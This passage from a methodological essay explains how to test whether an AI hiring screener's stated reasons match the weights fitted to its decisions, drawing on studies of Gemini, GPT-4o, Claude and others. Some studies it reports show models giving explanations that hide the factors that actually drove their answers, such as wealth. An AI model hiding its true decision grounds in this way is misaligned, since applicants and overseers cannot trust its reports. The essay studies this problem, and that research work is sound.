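where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. This formula consists entirely of interactions. Participants learned to estimate the values from feedback, and their estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84 on average. A plain sum of the three attributes with equal weights correlated at 0.97.

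An additive equation can closely fit scores that come entirely from interactions. Suppose a model scores applicants as ij + ik + jk, where i, j and k are attributes rated in whole numbers from 1 to 5. Raising i by one always increases the score, by between 2 and 10 depending on j and k, and by 6 on average. The same is true of j and k. If every combination of ratings appears equally often in the pool, an additive equation that gives each attribute a weight of 6 accounts for 95% of the variation in scores. Only the remaining 5% shows that the attributes interact.

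Dawes and Corrigan developed the argument in 1974. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the linearity that researchers kept finding in judges might be a property of linear models rather than of human judgment. Psychologists call a fitted equation like this a *paramorphic* representation, meaning that it simulates the judgments without implying that the judge computes a weighted sum.

Two equations that fit the data about equally well can also give very different predictions for unobserved cases. Kohli and Jedidi analysed cell samples from 569 patients with breast lumps, 212 of which were malignant. An additive logistic regression and a rule of the "at least two warning signs" type fitted almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −83.8 and −84.4. For a hypothetical sample with low values on two of the main indicators and high values on everything else, the logistic regression gave a probability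 of cancer of about 0.2%, while the other model gave one above 50%. No patient in the data had that combination, because cancer changes several features of a cell at once. An experimenter who writes the applicant profiles can include such combinations, so a good fit on a crossed pool is more informative than the same fit on historical files.

### Gemini's scores for freelancers

Hoffmann and colleagues tested for interactions in their freelancer experiment. They work at Malt, a European freelance marketplace, and based the 10,800 profiles and 16 project briefs on its data for full-stack developers, who program both the visible part of a website and the servers behind it. Everything was in French. The briefs differed in the recruiter's gender, company size, whether the developer could work remotely, and whether the job was full-time. All required the same programming tools and a daily rate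 of €400.

For each pair of profile and brief, Gemini estimated the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale, on which 2.5 meant 25%. The scores ranged from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Gemini scored applicants rather than accepting or rejecting them, so there was no pass mark to create interactions like those in the 16 profiles.

The reference candidate in the additive regression was a man with a European name and a master's degree who fit the brief in every respect. For each attribute, Hoffmann and colleagues list the largest effect of differing from this candidate.

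| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Unsuitable skills | −0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.52 |
| Wants to work remotely on an on-site project | −0.50 |
| Prefers different working hours | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree only | −0.06 |
| Previous employer was a small firm | −0.05 |
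| Experience in another industry | −0.04 |
| Woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

One completed project with a good review halved the penalty for having no reputation, and skills close to those requested lowered the score by 0.3 points instead of 0.7. The daily rate isn't conditionally monotone, since scores fell on both sides of €400. Dawes points out that a single-peaked attribute is easy to make monotone, for example by using the distance from the client's rate instead of a separate coefficient for each rate.

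One of Gemini's explanations described a rate below the client's offer as a possible sign of limited experience. If this is the reason for the penalty on low rates, the penalty should shrink when the profile shows nine years of experience. A product term for rate and experience would test this, but the paper reports interactions only with demographic groups and with features of the brief.

A random forest trained on the same attributes accounted for 93% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% for the additive regression. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude from the small gain that Gemini's scoring was largely additive in practice. The 90% is weak evidence by itself, because an additive regression would account for about 94% of the variation in the ellipse formula, which has no additive terms. The comparison with the forest is better evidence, since a forest could have found strong interactions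 if there were any. The researchers measured the forest's fit on its training data, which usually overstates a forest's accuracy, so its advantage on new profiles may be less than 3 percentage points. Interactions may not explain all of the remaining variation. If Gemini answered mostly in whole numbers, rounding alone would account for about 5% of the variation in scores.

To find out whether Gemini treated groups differently, they added product terms between the group and every other attribute. In simplified form, the equation is

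score = α + θ × group + Σ βₖxₖ + Σ φₖ(xₖ × group)

Here α is the score of the reference candidate, and βₖ is the effect of attribute k in the reference group. The coefficient θ is the comparison group's disadvantage when every attribute matches the brief, and φₖ is how much the effect of attribute k differs for that group.

Across the pool, men with Arabic names scored almost exactly the same on average as men with European names, but this average combined differences in both directions. When everything matched, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower. Their penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller, so they scored 0.045 higher among inexperienced candidates who otherwise matched. Their penalty for having no reputation was 0.068 points larger, so they scored 0.094 lower among candidates who lacked only a reputation.

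Women and men had the same baseline score, but Gemini penalised women more for low rates and for experience in another industry, and less for lacking experience or a master's degree. Having only a bachelor's degree lowered a candidate's score by nearly 0.10 when everything else matched, but reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.066.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this as "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" for different groups, which is too strong a claim for effects this small. The reduction of 0.071 is about 3% of the penalty for inexperience, and a gap of 0.094 points is less than one percentage point in the estimated probability of hiring. The researchers tested dozens of interactions at the 5% level and report no correction for multiple tests. They clustered their standard errors by brief, and with only 16 clusters such errors tend to be too small. A coarse scale can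 also create small interactions, as a pass mark can, because the same improvement may raise one candidate to the next whole number and leave another's score unchanged.

Their conclusion that minority candidates lose more when their other signals are weak also fits only some of the results. It holds for Arabic-named men without a reputation, but the penalties for inexperience and unsuitable skills were smaller for this group. Still, a difference of a tenth of a point could matter if a client contacts only the few top scorers among hundreds of similar candidates.

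The briefs changed the weights too. Gemini penalized inexperience more heavily when the brief came from a large company or offered full-time work. On remote projects, it put more weight on skills, experience and reputation, and gave slightly lower scores to women and to men with Arabic names. The recruiter's gender had no significant effect on the weights. An experimenter checking rationales for a particular job should therefore estimate the weights using that job's description.

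Comparing candidates side by side seemed to make a larger difference. In a preliminary test, Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank random groups of three profiles and calculated each attribute's share of the total weight. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation lost much of their share. The shares for names, education, previous employers and industry rose. The researchers suggest that details with little effect when candidates are scored separately can help distinguish otherwise similar candidates.

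Part of this shift may be arithmetic. The shares have to add up to 100%, so a fall in the share for experience raises the others even if their effects stay the same. The ranking prompt printed in the paper is identical to the scoring prompt and asks for a score out of ten, so readers can't check what instruction Gemini received. An employer who ranks applicants would still be unwise to rely on weights estimated from separate scores.

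The near-zero average effects also failed to hold when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring with freelancers who write web content for search engines. The additive regression still accounted for 86.5% of the variation, and skills mattered much more. But candidates with women's names scored significantly lower on average than men with European names, and men with Arabic names scored slightly higher.

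## Comparing the criteria a rationale cites with the fitted weights

The fitted weights are numbers and the model's rationales are sentences, so the experimenter first has to record which criteria each rationale cites. (The experimenter could also ask the model to report its weights as numbers, but applicants and managers read the sentences.) The experimenter can then check whether a cited criterion affects decisions across the applicant pool, whether it was decisive for the applicant who received the rationale, and whether the rationale omits a criterion with a larger weight. A reason can pass one check and fail another, so each check needs its own score.

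### Coding the rationales

The coded table has one row for each rationale and one column for each attribute. An entry is −1 if the model cited the attribute against the applicant, +1 if it cited it in the applicant's favour, and 0 if it did neither. The sign matters because a model might describe six previous employers as a weakness even though its decisions favour applicants who have had many.

Some reasons fit none of these columns. The model may cite something that doesn't vary across the pool, such as poor formatting, or write something too vague to assign, such as "not competitive as a whole". The experimenter can't score either kind but should report how common they are. If the model often cites formatting, it is worth adding formatting to the pool as an attribute and running the applicants again. Another column should record whether the stated fact is true of the file, the kind of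 check that *Can AI Judge You?* calls fidelity. Citing a missing certificate when the file contains one is a different mistake from citing a real but irrelevant shortcoming.

A rationale can mention an attribute without citing it as a reason. "The applicant has a certificate but lacks experience" mentions both attributes but cites only the lack of experience as a reason for rejection. Luo and colleagues faced this problem with questions that contained a hint about the answer. They instructed their coding model to count the hint as a reason only if the explanation relied on it, and not if the explanation merely mentioned the hinted option or argued against it. The experimenter also needs rules for ambiguous phrases, such as "limited practical background", which could refer to experience or software skill. The experimenter should set these rules before seeing the weights, so that knowing which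 attributes matter can't influence the coding.

A second language model usually does the coding, because there may be thousands of rationales. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to code which factors GPT-3.5 cited when it chose between the two nursing candidates described earlier. They checked 20 of the explanations by hand and found that all 20 were coded correctly. That is encouraging, but a model that miscoded 14% of explanations would still get all 20 right about one time in 20.

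Simple text-matching rules can make errors too. Rastogi used them throughout and then checked them against the records. One rule searched for "son" to detect complaints about missing parentage, but it also matched "person" and "Johnson", and misclassified 112 of 127 items. Another rule was meant to identify the model's choice, but in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, it returned the option the model had rejected. Without a correction for this error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

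Two people should therefore code a random sample of the rationales, perhaps 200, without seeing each other's answers or the coding model's. Raw agreement can be misleading for criteria that rarely come up, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of rationales on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder marks the certificate as cited in 10% of rationales, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. The experimenter should calculate kappa separately for each attribute, both between the human coders and between the coding model and each of them.

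### A score for each question

The experimenter can now join the coded table to the decisions and the weights. The formulas below are for rejections. For acceptances, the experimenter reverses them, removing a cited strength instead of correcting a shortcoming.

Let c_ik be 1 if rationale i cites attribute k against the applicant and 0 otherwise. Let w_k be the average rise in the acceptance rate across the pool when attribute k improves from the criticised level to the level the job requires. The *weight score* is

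weight score = Σ c_ik × 1(w_k > δ) / Σ c_ik

The sums cover every rationale and attribute, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. δ is the smallest weight the experimenter considers meaningful, such as 5 percentage points. The score is the share of citations that name a criterion with a meaningful weight in the direction claimed.

A criterion can carry weight in general and still be irrelevant to a particular applicant, like experience for the unlicensed accountants in the earlier example. The *decisiveness score* tests the individual case:

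decisiveness score = Σ c_ik × (p_ik − p_i) / Σ c_ik

Here p_i is the acceptance rate for applicant i over repeated runs, and p_ik is the acceptance rate for the matching profile, which differs from applicant i only in attribute k. A crossed pool already contains that profile, so the experimenter can look up the decisions on it. The score doesn't use the regression, so a badly chosen equation can't distort it. If an attribute has several levels, the matching profile should have the level that the rationale implies would be enough. For example, if the model rejected an applicant for having "only two years of experience" when the job asks for five, the matching profile should have five years.

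Repeated runs are necessary here. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of an explanation's faithfulness, because both answers and explanations can vary between identical calls. Suppose a model departs from its usual decision in 10% of runs, and its rationale attributes a rejection to a break in work history that has no effect. If the matching profile were run only once, there would be a 10% chance that the model accepted it, which would make the break look decisive. Subtracting p_i removes this error, provided that p_i comes from fresh runs and not from the one that produced the rejection. The score is also close to zero when the rejection itself was a fluke, because no shortcoming in the file explains a single rejection of an applicant the model accepts in nine runs out of ten.

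Editing an application can change a decision regardless of what the new text says. In one of Rastogi's experiments, adding the same irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile was more likely to switch the model's choice to that candidate if the model had named them as its rejected option. In 36 cases the sentence switched the choice only when added to the named candidate, and in 9 only when added to one the model hadn't mentioned. The effect of supplying a missing fact, described at the start, also weakened when the fact and the irrelevant sentence fitted the text about equally smoothly. The odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A crossed pool has less of this problem because both profiles are complete applications in the same format. Screening a reworded version of the original applicant will show how often a change of wording alone reverses the decision.

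The *omission score* compares what the rationale cites with what it leaves out:

omission score = (1/N) × Σ 1(heaviest uncited − heaviest cited > δ)

For each of the N rationales, "heaviest cited" is the largest w_k among the shortcomings that rationale cites, and "heaviest uncited" is the largest among the applicant's other shortcomings. A lower score is better. If the earlier tests found a cutoff or another interaction, the experimenter should use weights estimated from similar applicants, such as those without a licence.

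The weight score tests for unsound reasons across the applicant pool, and the decisiveness score tests for them in the individual applicant's case. The omission score tests for incomplete reasons, but less strictly than the definition from Luo and colleagues, under which almost any short reason would count as incomplete.

### Scoring the sixteen profiles

In the 16-profile example, the model rejects eight applicants. Suppose it tells the four with a break in their work history that the break was the reason. Of the other four, it tells the three without experience that they lack experience, and the last that they lack a certificate.

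| Experience | Software skill | Certificate | Work history | Reason given | Carries weight? | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | unbroken | experience | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | unbroken | experience | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | unbroken | experience | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | unbroken | certificate | yes | yes |
| the same four combinations | | | break | break | no | no |

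Four of the eight reasons cite a criterion with weight, so the weight score is 50%. Three cite a decisive criterion, so the decisiveness score is 38%. The two scores differ because one applicant has an unbroken history but none of the other attributes, so no single attribute is decisive for that applicant. The omission score is 50% because the four applicants with a break in their history each lack at least two attributes that carry weight, and the model mentioned none of those attributes.

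Two of the eight rejected applicants have none of the useful attributes, so even a model that always cited the best available reason would score 75% on decisiveness. It could score higher by citing two shortcomings for these applicants, because experience and a certificate together would raise their total to 5. When a rationale cites several criteria, the experimenter should also look up the profile in which all of them have improved. The cited set should count as decisive only if no smaller part of it would have reversed the decision. Otherwise a rationale that listed every shortcoming would always count as decisive, since correcting them all makes any rejected applicant the strongest in the pool.

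### How often the model could have cited a criterion

The model can truthfully cite a shortcoming only to an applicant who has it. How often it cites an attribute therefore depends partly on how many rejected applicants have that shortcoming, so the simpler comparison of citation frequency with the attribute's weight can mislead. In the example, the model cites the break in 50% of rejections, experience in 38%, the certificate in 13% and software skill in none. Among rejected applicants with the relevant shortcoming, the rates are 100% for the break (four of four), 50% for experience (three of six), 17% for the certificate and 0% for software skill.

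The difference can reverse a conclusion when some shortcomings are more common than others. Suppose 10% of rejected applicants lack a degree, and the model cites this every time. The other 90% lack experience, and the model cites this for a third of them. It therefore cites experience in 30% of all rejections and the degree in only 10%. An experimenter who compared those figures with the weights could conclude that the model was hiding the importance of degrees.

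Applicants who share the shortcoming can still differ in other ways, because the criteria are crossed in the full pool but not among rejected applicants. In the example, every rejected applicant with experience lacks both software skill and a certificate, since having either would have been enough to pass. An experimenter who wants to know when the model cites experience instead of a missing certificate should compare applicants who lack both experience and a certificate.

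### When a weight counts as zero

To call a reason unsound, the experimenter has to show that the cited criterion has little or no weight. A non-significant coefficient doesn't show this. In the pool of 192 accounting applicants, a yes/no attribute splits the applicants into two groups of 96. If the model accepts about half of each group and judges every applicant once, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. An estimate of 4 points would not be significant, but the true effect could be anywhere between −10 and 18. (The opposite mistake is possible too, since perfect separation can give the most important attribute a very high p-value.)

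An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter sets the bound δ in advance and treats the weight as negligible only if both of these hold:

w − 1.645 × SE > −δ

w + 1.645 × SE < δ

Here w is the estimated weight and SE is its standard error. Together the conditions require the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the bounds. If the interval lies entirely above δ, the attribute has a meaningful weight. In all other cases the attribute is undetermined, and the experimenter should report citations of it separately instead of counting them as errors.

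With a bound of 5 points and two independent groups, this takes about 1,100 decisions even if the estimated difference is exactly zero. Comparing matched profiles often takes far fewer. The 192 applicants form 96 pairs whose members differ only in, say, whether they have had a career break. If the model makes the same decision for both members of every pair, and the pairs can be treated as a random sample of similar applicants, the experimenter can be 95% confident that a career break would change no more than about 3% of decisions on such applicants. The pairs also show whether a career break helps some applicants and hurts others, which an average weight of zero could hide.

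### Baselines for the scores

A decisiveness score of 38% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some reasons will be decisive by chance. One baseline reassigns the model's reasons at random, giving each to a rejected applicant who has the shortcoming it cites. Without that restriction, some applicants would receive reasons that their files obviously contradict, and the model's own reasons would look better than they are. Another baseline picks one of each applicant's shortcomings at random, without using the rationales.

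| Source of the reasons | Weight score | Decisiveness score | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| The model's reasons, reassigned | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| A random shortcoming | 84% | 63% | 16% |
| The best possible single reason | 100% | 75% | 0% |

Reassignment can't change the weight score, because each criterion still appears the same number of times. It tests whether the reasons fit the particular applicants who received them, and in this example they hardly do. With only eight reasons, the difference between 38% and 33% is too small to be meaningful. In a larger pool, the experimenter could repeat the reassignment a thousand times and see how often it matches or beats the model's actual score. The comparison with random shortcomings is more damaging, because picking a weakness at random from each applicant's list would score much higher than the model does.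 The model scores lower because it always cites the break when there is one.

A harder baseline uses reasons written by a second language model that sees only the job advertisement, the applicant's profile and the outcome. This comparison is needed because, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, a model asked to explain an answer performs a separate computation, which might reconstruct a plausible story from the answer alone. If the second model's reasons are decisive as often as the screening model's own, the screening model's rationales contain no more information about the decision than an informed guess. Those rationales may still be true, because a rejection for missing a stated requirement can be easy to guess correctly.

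Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a baseline of this kind outside hiring. They asked 18 models to make yes/no predictions about people from short profiles, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company, and to choose between outcomes in moral dilemmas. As in the earlier test for vague rationales, they measured how much the explanations improved a predictor's guesses about similar cases:

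NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. An NSG of 1 means that the explanation allows perfect prediction, and a negative value means that it makes the predictor worse. The models' own explanations were consistently more useful than explanations from other models that had given the same answer to the original question, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations can contain information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. It doesn't show whether the same advantage would appear in hiring, where the job advertisement makes the likely reasons easier to guess.

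### One reason or all of them

The number of reasons a prompt asks for affects every score. A model asked for its main reason has to leave out other true ones, and if it is asked for all its reasons, it may list weaknesses that did not affect its decision.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) describe this comparison as a classification problem. They inserted a word into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation included the word. The hit rate is the share of influential words that the explanations include, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uninfluential words they include. An earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues counted only the hits, and Siegel and colleagues prove that a model could get a perfect score on it by repeating the whole question in every explanation.

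The same calculation works for the 16 profiles if each shortcoming of each rejected applicant counts as one case. Of the 22 shortcomings, 12 are decisive. The model cites 3 of the 12 decisive ones and 5 of the 10 others, giving a hit rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. A model that listed every shortcoming would score 100% on both. A model that always gave one true reason where one existed could cite only 6 of the 12, so the prompt would cap its hit rate at 50%. The decisiveness score doesn't penalise short reasons in this way, so it is better suited to cases where the employer asks for only the main reason.

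Siegel and colleagues propose the correlation between influence and citation as a measure that a model can't raise just by citing more. In the example it is −0.26, so the model is less likely to cite a shortcoming when it is decisive. But the correlation also depends on how common influential factors are. When they are rare, false alarms lower it more than omissions do, and two pools with the same hit and false-alarm rates could give different correlations. As an alternative, they propose running the model with several prompts, from "concise" to "comprehensive", and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each. The area under the curve is 0.5 when citations are unrelated to influence and 1 when the model can name every influential factor and nothing else.

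An experimenter could do the same with separate prompts for the main reason, up to four reasons (in line with American credit practice) and all the reasons. Each prompt needs its own regression.

### Writing the reason before or after the decision

Siegel and colleagues distinguish *causal faithfulness*, in which the answer depends on the written reasoning, from *explanatory faithfulness*, in which the text correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Text can be causally faithful only if the model writes it before the answer. The three scores above measure explanatory faithfulness, which is possible whether the model gives its reason before or after its answer, so they work in both cases.

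The order of the explanation and the decision can still affect the results. In Siegel and colleagues' experiments, models tended to be more certain of their answers after writing an explanation, and inserted words produced fewer intermediate changes in probability. In applicant screening, fewer applicants might therefore get mixed decisions across runs, which would make separation more likely.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of demographic bias in hiring, compares prompting for only a verdict or score with prompting for two or three sentences of explanation first. An experimenter testing rationales should add a third version, in which the explanation follows the verdict. Comparing the weights fitted to each version's decisions will show whether the rationale, or its position, changes the policy. Putting the decision first may achieve less than it seems to if the model reasons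 at length before its visible reply, because that reasoning may already have determined the grounds for the decision.

### Matton and colleagues' concept effects

The closest published method to this comparison is the one in *Walk the Talk?*. Matton and colleagues tested whether the parts of a question that a model's explanations cite are the ones that affect its answers. They call these parts *concepts*, and they correspond roughly to attributes. For each question, GPT-4o lists the concepts and edits the text to remove each one or change its value, leaving everything else the same. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept C in question x is

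CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(answer | C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | original x) )

Here c′ is an alternative value of the concept, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the probability that the model's explanation implies that C influenced the answer. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

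Matton and colleagues measure effects within each question because an explanation is supposed to describe one particular decision. In this respect, their method is closer to the decisiveness score than to the fitted weights. Fifty runs give an imprecise estimate of a single edit's effect, so Matton and colleagues use a hierarchical model to include information from similar concepts in other questions. They assume that concepts in the same category, such as personal identity, have effects of similar size but not necessarily in the same direction.

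The researchers applied the method to 30 questions designed to elicit social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined". Each table cell gives a concept's causal effect, followed by how often the model's explanations cited that concept.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
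|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said this was because the men's actions were ambiguous. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help with the measurements, although the actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model cautious about groups of people, and that its explanations hid this. Similarly, a hiring model could become more lenient when a file mentions a disability but explain its decision only in terms of skills.

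The single score can be hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 gets 0.72 even though wealth, which has the second-largest effect on its answers, hardly ever appears in its rationales. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so they vary too little for a meaningful correlation with the citations. Its score of 0.45 (90% interval −0.18 to 1.00) must come from tiny differences between the effects or from information borrowed from other questions.

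Across the 30 questions, average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30. The intervals overlap heavily, so it is uncertain whether GPT-3.5, the oldest model, is more faithful than the others. In one medical question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never mentioned her mental state, which had an effect of 0.32. These models are all more than two years old, but the method would work on newer ones.

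A version of the score averages zero over the eight rejections in the 16-profile example. It measures causal effect by the absolute change in acceptance rate, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when a decision reverses every time. The correlation is 0.58 for each of the three decisive reasons and −0.58 for three of the reasons that cite the break. It is undefined for the two applicants with none of the useful attributes, because no single change affects their decisions. The model gives good reasons to most applicants with unbroken histories and bad ones to everyone else, but an average of zero would suggest that the reasons were unrelated to the decisions. Matton and colleagues recommend looking at patterns within categories of concepts as well as the total, and the pattern is more useful here.

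A crossed pool also avoids some of the method's practical problems. GPT-4o occasionally made incomplete edits, such as removing the word "man" from a patient's description but leaving "he". Removing a concept may also have little effect if the model can infer it from the remaining text. Deleting a patient's anorexia diagnosis hardly changed the answers, perhaps because the question still described her refusing meals and claiming to be fat. A résumé that omitted the applicant's years of experience but still listed dated jobs would have the same problem. Mayne and colleagues add that changing one concept at a time can't test how concepts interact. They compare real profiles that differ in up to two features, whereas a crossed pool contains every combination.

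The advantage of Matton and colleagues' approach is that it works on existing questions and doesn't require the researcher to list the concepts in advance. An employer could use it on a sample of real applications to find criteria that the designer of a crossed pool hadn't thought of.

### Removing what the rationale leaves out

Matton's group later developed a way to correct incomplete explanations. Instead of changing the explanation, the method that Luo and colleagues published in September 2026 changes the question so that uncited factors can't affect the answer. It has four steps:

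1. A second model lists the concepts in the question.
2. The model under test answers and explains, and the second model identifies which concepts the explanation credits.
3. The second model deletes all the others from the question.
4. The model under test answers the shortened question in a fresh context, and this answer and explanation replace the first ones.

In the nursing example, if the explanation cited age and personal qualities, the candidates' genders would be removed before the model under test answered again. The final explanation is complete if the second model makes no mistakes and the model under test cites the same concepts both times.

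Luo and colleagues first tested the method on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation between causal effects and citations rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for the open model Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another, Gemma-4-12B. This was a favourable test because each question contained only one planted hint, which was easy to remove. On 100 of the social-bias questions, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen, with wide, overlapping intervals. Qwen cited different concepts on different runs, so the method kept deleting different concepts and introduced about as many hidden influences as it removed.

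For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, they also counted individual faults. They standardised the causal effects and citation rates within each question, then called a concept hidden if its effect exceeded its citation rate by more than one standard deviation, and unsound if the reverse was true. The method reduced the number of hidden concepts from 12 to 6. It isn't designed to fix unsound concepts, of which there were 25 before the correction. Combining the method with a technique that splits a question into parts and answers each in a separate context reduced the number of unsound concepts to 12.

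The method can't correct an unsound reason for rejecting an applicant. If the model tells an applicant that the reason was a break in work history, the second model deletes everything else from the file. The invented scoring rule then gives the file 0 points and rejects it again, so the model can keep citing the break.

The method can also harm applicants if the prompt asks for only one reason. An applicant with experience and a certificate has 5 points and passes. If the rationale cites only the experience, the second model deletes the certificate, the total falls to 3, and the applicant is rejected. An employer using the method would need to ask for every reason, or restrict deletion to information that should never count, such as names. The experimenter would then have to fit the weights again, because deleting parts of the application changes the policy as well as the explanation.

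## Evidence on how well stated reasons match fitted weights

Psychologists have compared people's stated weights with their fitted weights for more than fifty years, and researchers have recently begun to do the same with language models. Most of these studies ask the person or model to give each attribute a numerical weight. Fewer have tested the reasons given for individual decisions, which may be misleading even when the stated weights are accurate.

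### What people know about their own weights

Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that judges tended to overstate the weight they gave to minor attributes and understate the weight they gave to major ones. A few attributes usually accounted for most of a judge's decisions, but the judge claimed to rely on many.

Suppose a recruiter's fitted weights are 60% for experience, 25% for software skill, 10% for a certificate and 5% for a degree, but the recruiter reports 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The reported weight for a degree is three times the fitted one. Yet the correlation between the two sets of weights, the usual measure of self-insight, is 0.92, because correlation ignores how widely the numbers are spread. Experimenters should therefore compare the sizes of the weights as well as their correlation.

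Asking judges for numerical weights may also underestimate what they know. In experiments published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed participants several fitted policies and asked them to pick out their own. Many succeeded, which suggests that people can recognise a policy they would struggle to state. An experimenter could give a language model the same test, but all the policies shown would have to be plausible, or the model could succeed by choosing the most sensible one.

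Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, tested people's self-insight about choosing a school. Each participant made 14 choices among three invented high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. Participants then estimated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The fitted weight of attribute j was

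weight_j = 100 × (max U_j − min U_j) / Σ (max U_i − min U_i)

U_j stands for the values the participant's choices implied for the five levels of attribute j, and the sum covers all seven attributes. As with the rankings discussed earlier, a wider range of levels would give an attribute a larger weight.

Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. It was about the same for parents of teenagers (0.54) as for a sample that included people without children (0.52). When participants instead rated each attribute's importance from 1 to 9, the correlation was lower, at about 0.4 in both samples, but the difference was not clearly significant.

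Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of seven weights, so even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1. To find a realistic maximum, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated participants who chose exactly as their stated weights implied. Their correlations averaged 0.79 and 0.77 in the first two studies, so the real participants reached about two-thirds of the maximum. Running the same simulation for a language model would show how much of a mismatch comes from the regression.

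The stated weights predicted a different school from the fitted weights in 16% to 21% of choices, a modest share given the low correlations. Two quite different sets of weights often favour the same option, particularly when one option is better on most attributes.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found much better self-insight in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes each, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlations between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes to rent, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to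 worse than chance.

These results surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 of them to predict the average correlation for homes, and the mean prediction was 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three people made.

The gap between the two sets of studies is smaller than it looks, because they calculated different correlations. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated stated and fitted weights across people for each attribute, while Morris and colleagues correlated them across attributes for each person. Suppose every recruiter gives experience about half the weight and a certificate about a tenth, and reports this correctly. Each recruiter's own correlation will be close to 1. But if the recruiters who give experience slightly more weight than their colleagues don't report slightly more, the correlation across recruiters will be zero for experience. Morris and colleagues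 also estimated each person's weights from far more choices and told participants from the start to pay attention to how they chose.

People can also report their weights accurately because everyone knows roughly what matters in a home. To test this, the researchers showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they described that participant's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something about their own decisions that the observers did not infer from common sense or from the choices.

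Morris and colleagues also criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of their own participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts such as relying on one attribute. If the regression equation doesn't match how someone decides, an accurate report of their reasons can look wrong. Similarly, a language model's correct statement that it rejected everyone without a licence could look wrong if the experimenter compared it only with an additive regression.

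### Models that report their weights as numbers

Guessing the weights from common sense is an even greater problem with language models, because they were trained on a great deal of text about what people look for in homes, schools and job applicants. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training models to follow weights that nobody could guess.

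Researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers drew each character's weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

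The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each model's new choices for each character. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
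|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

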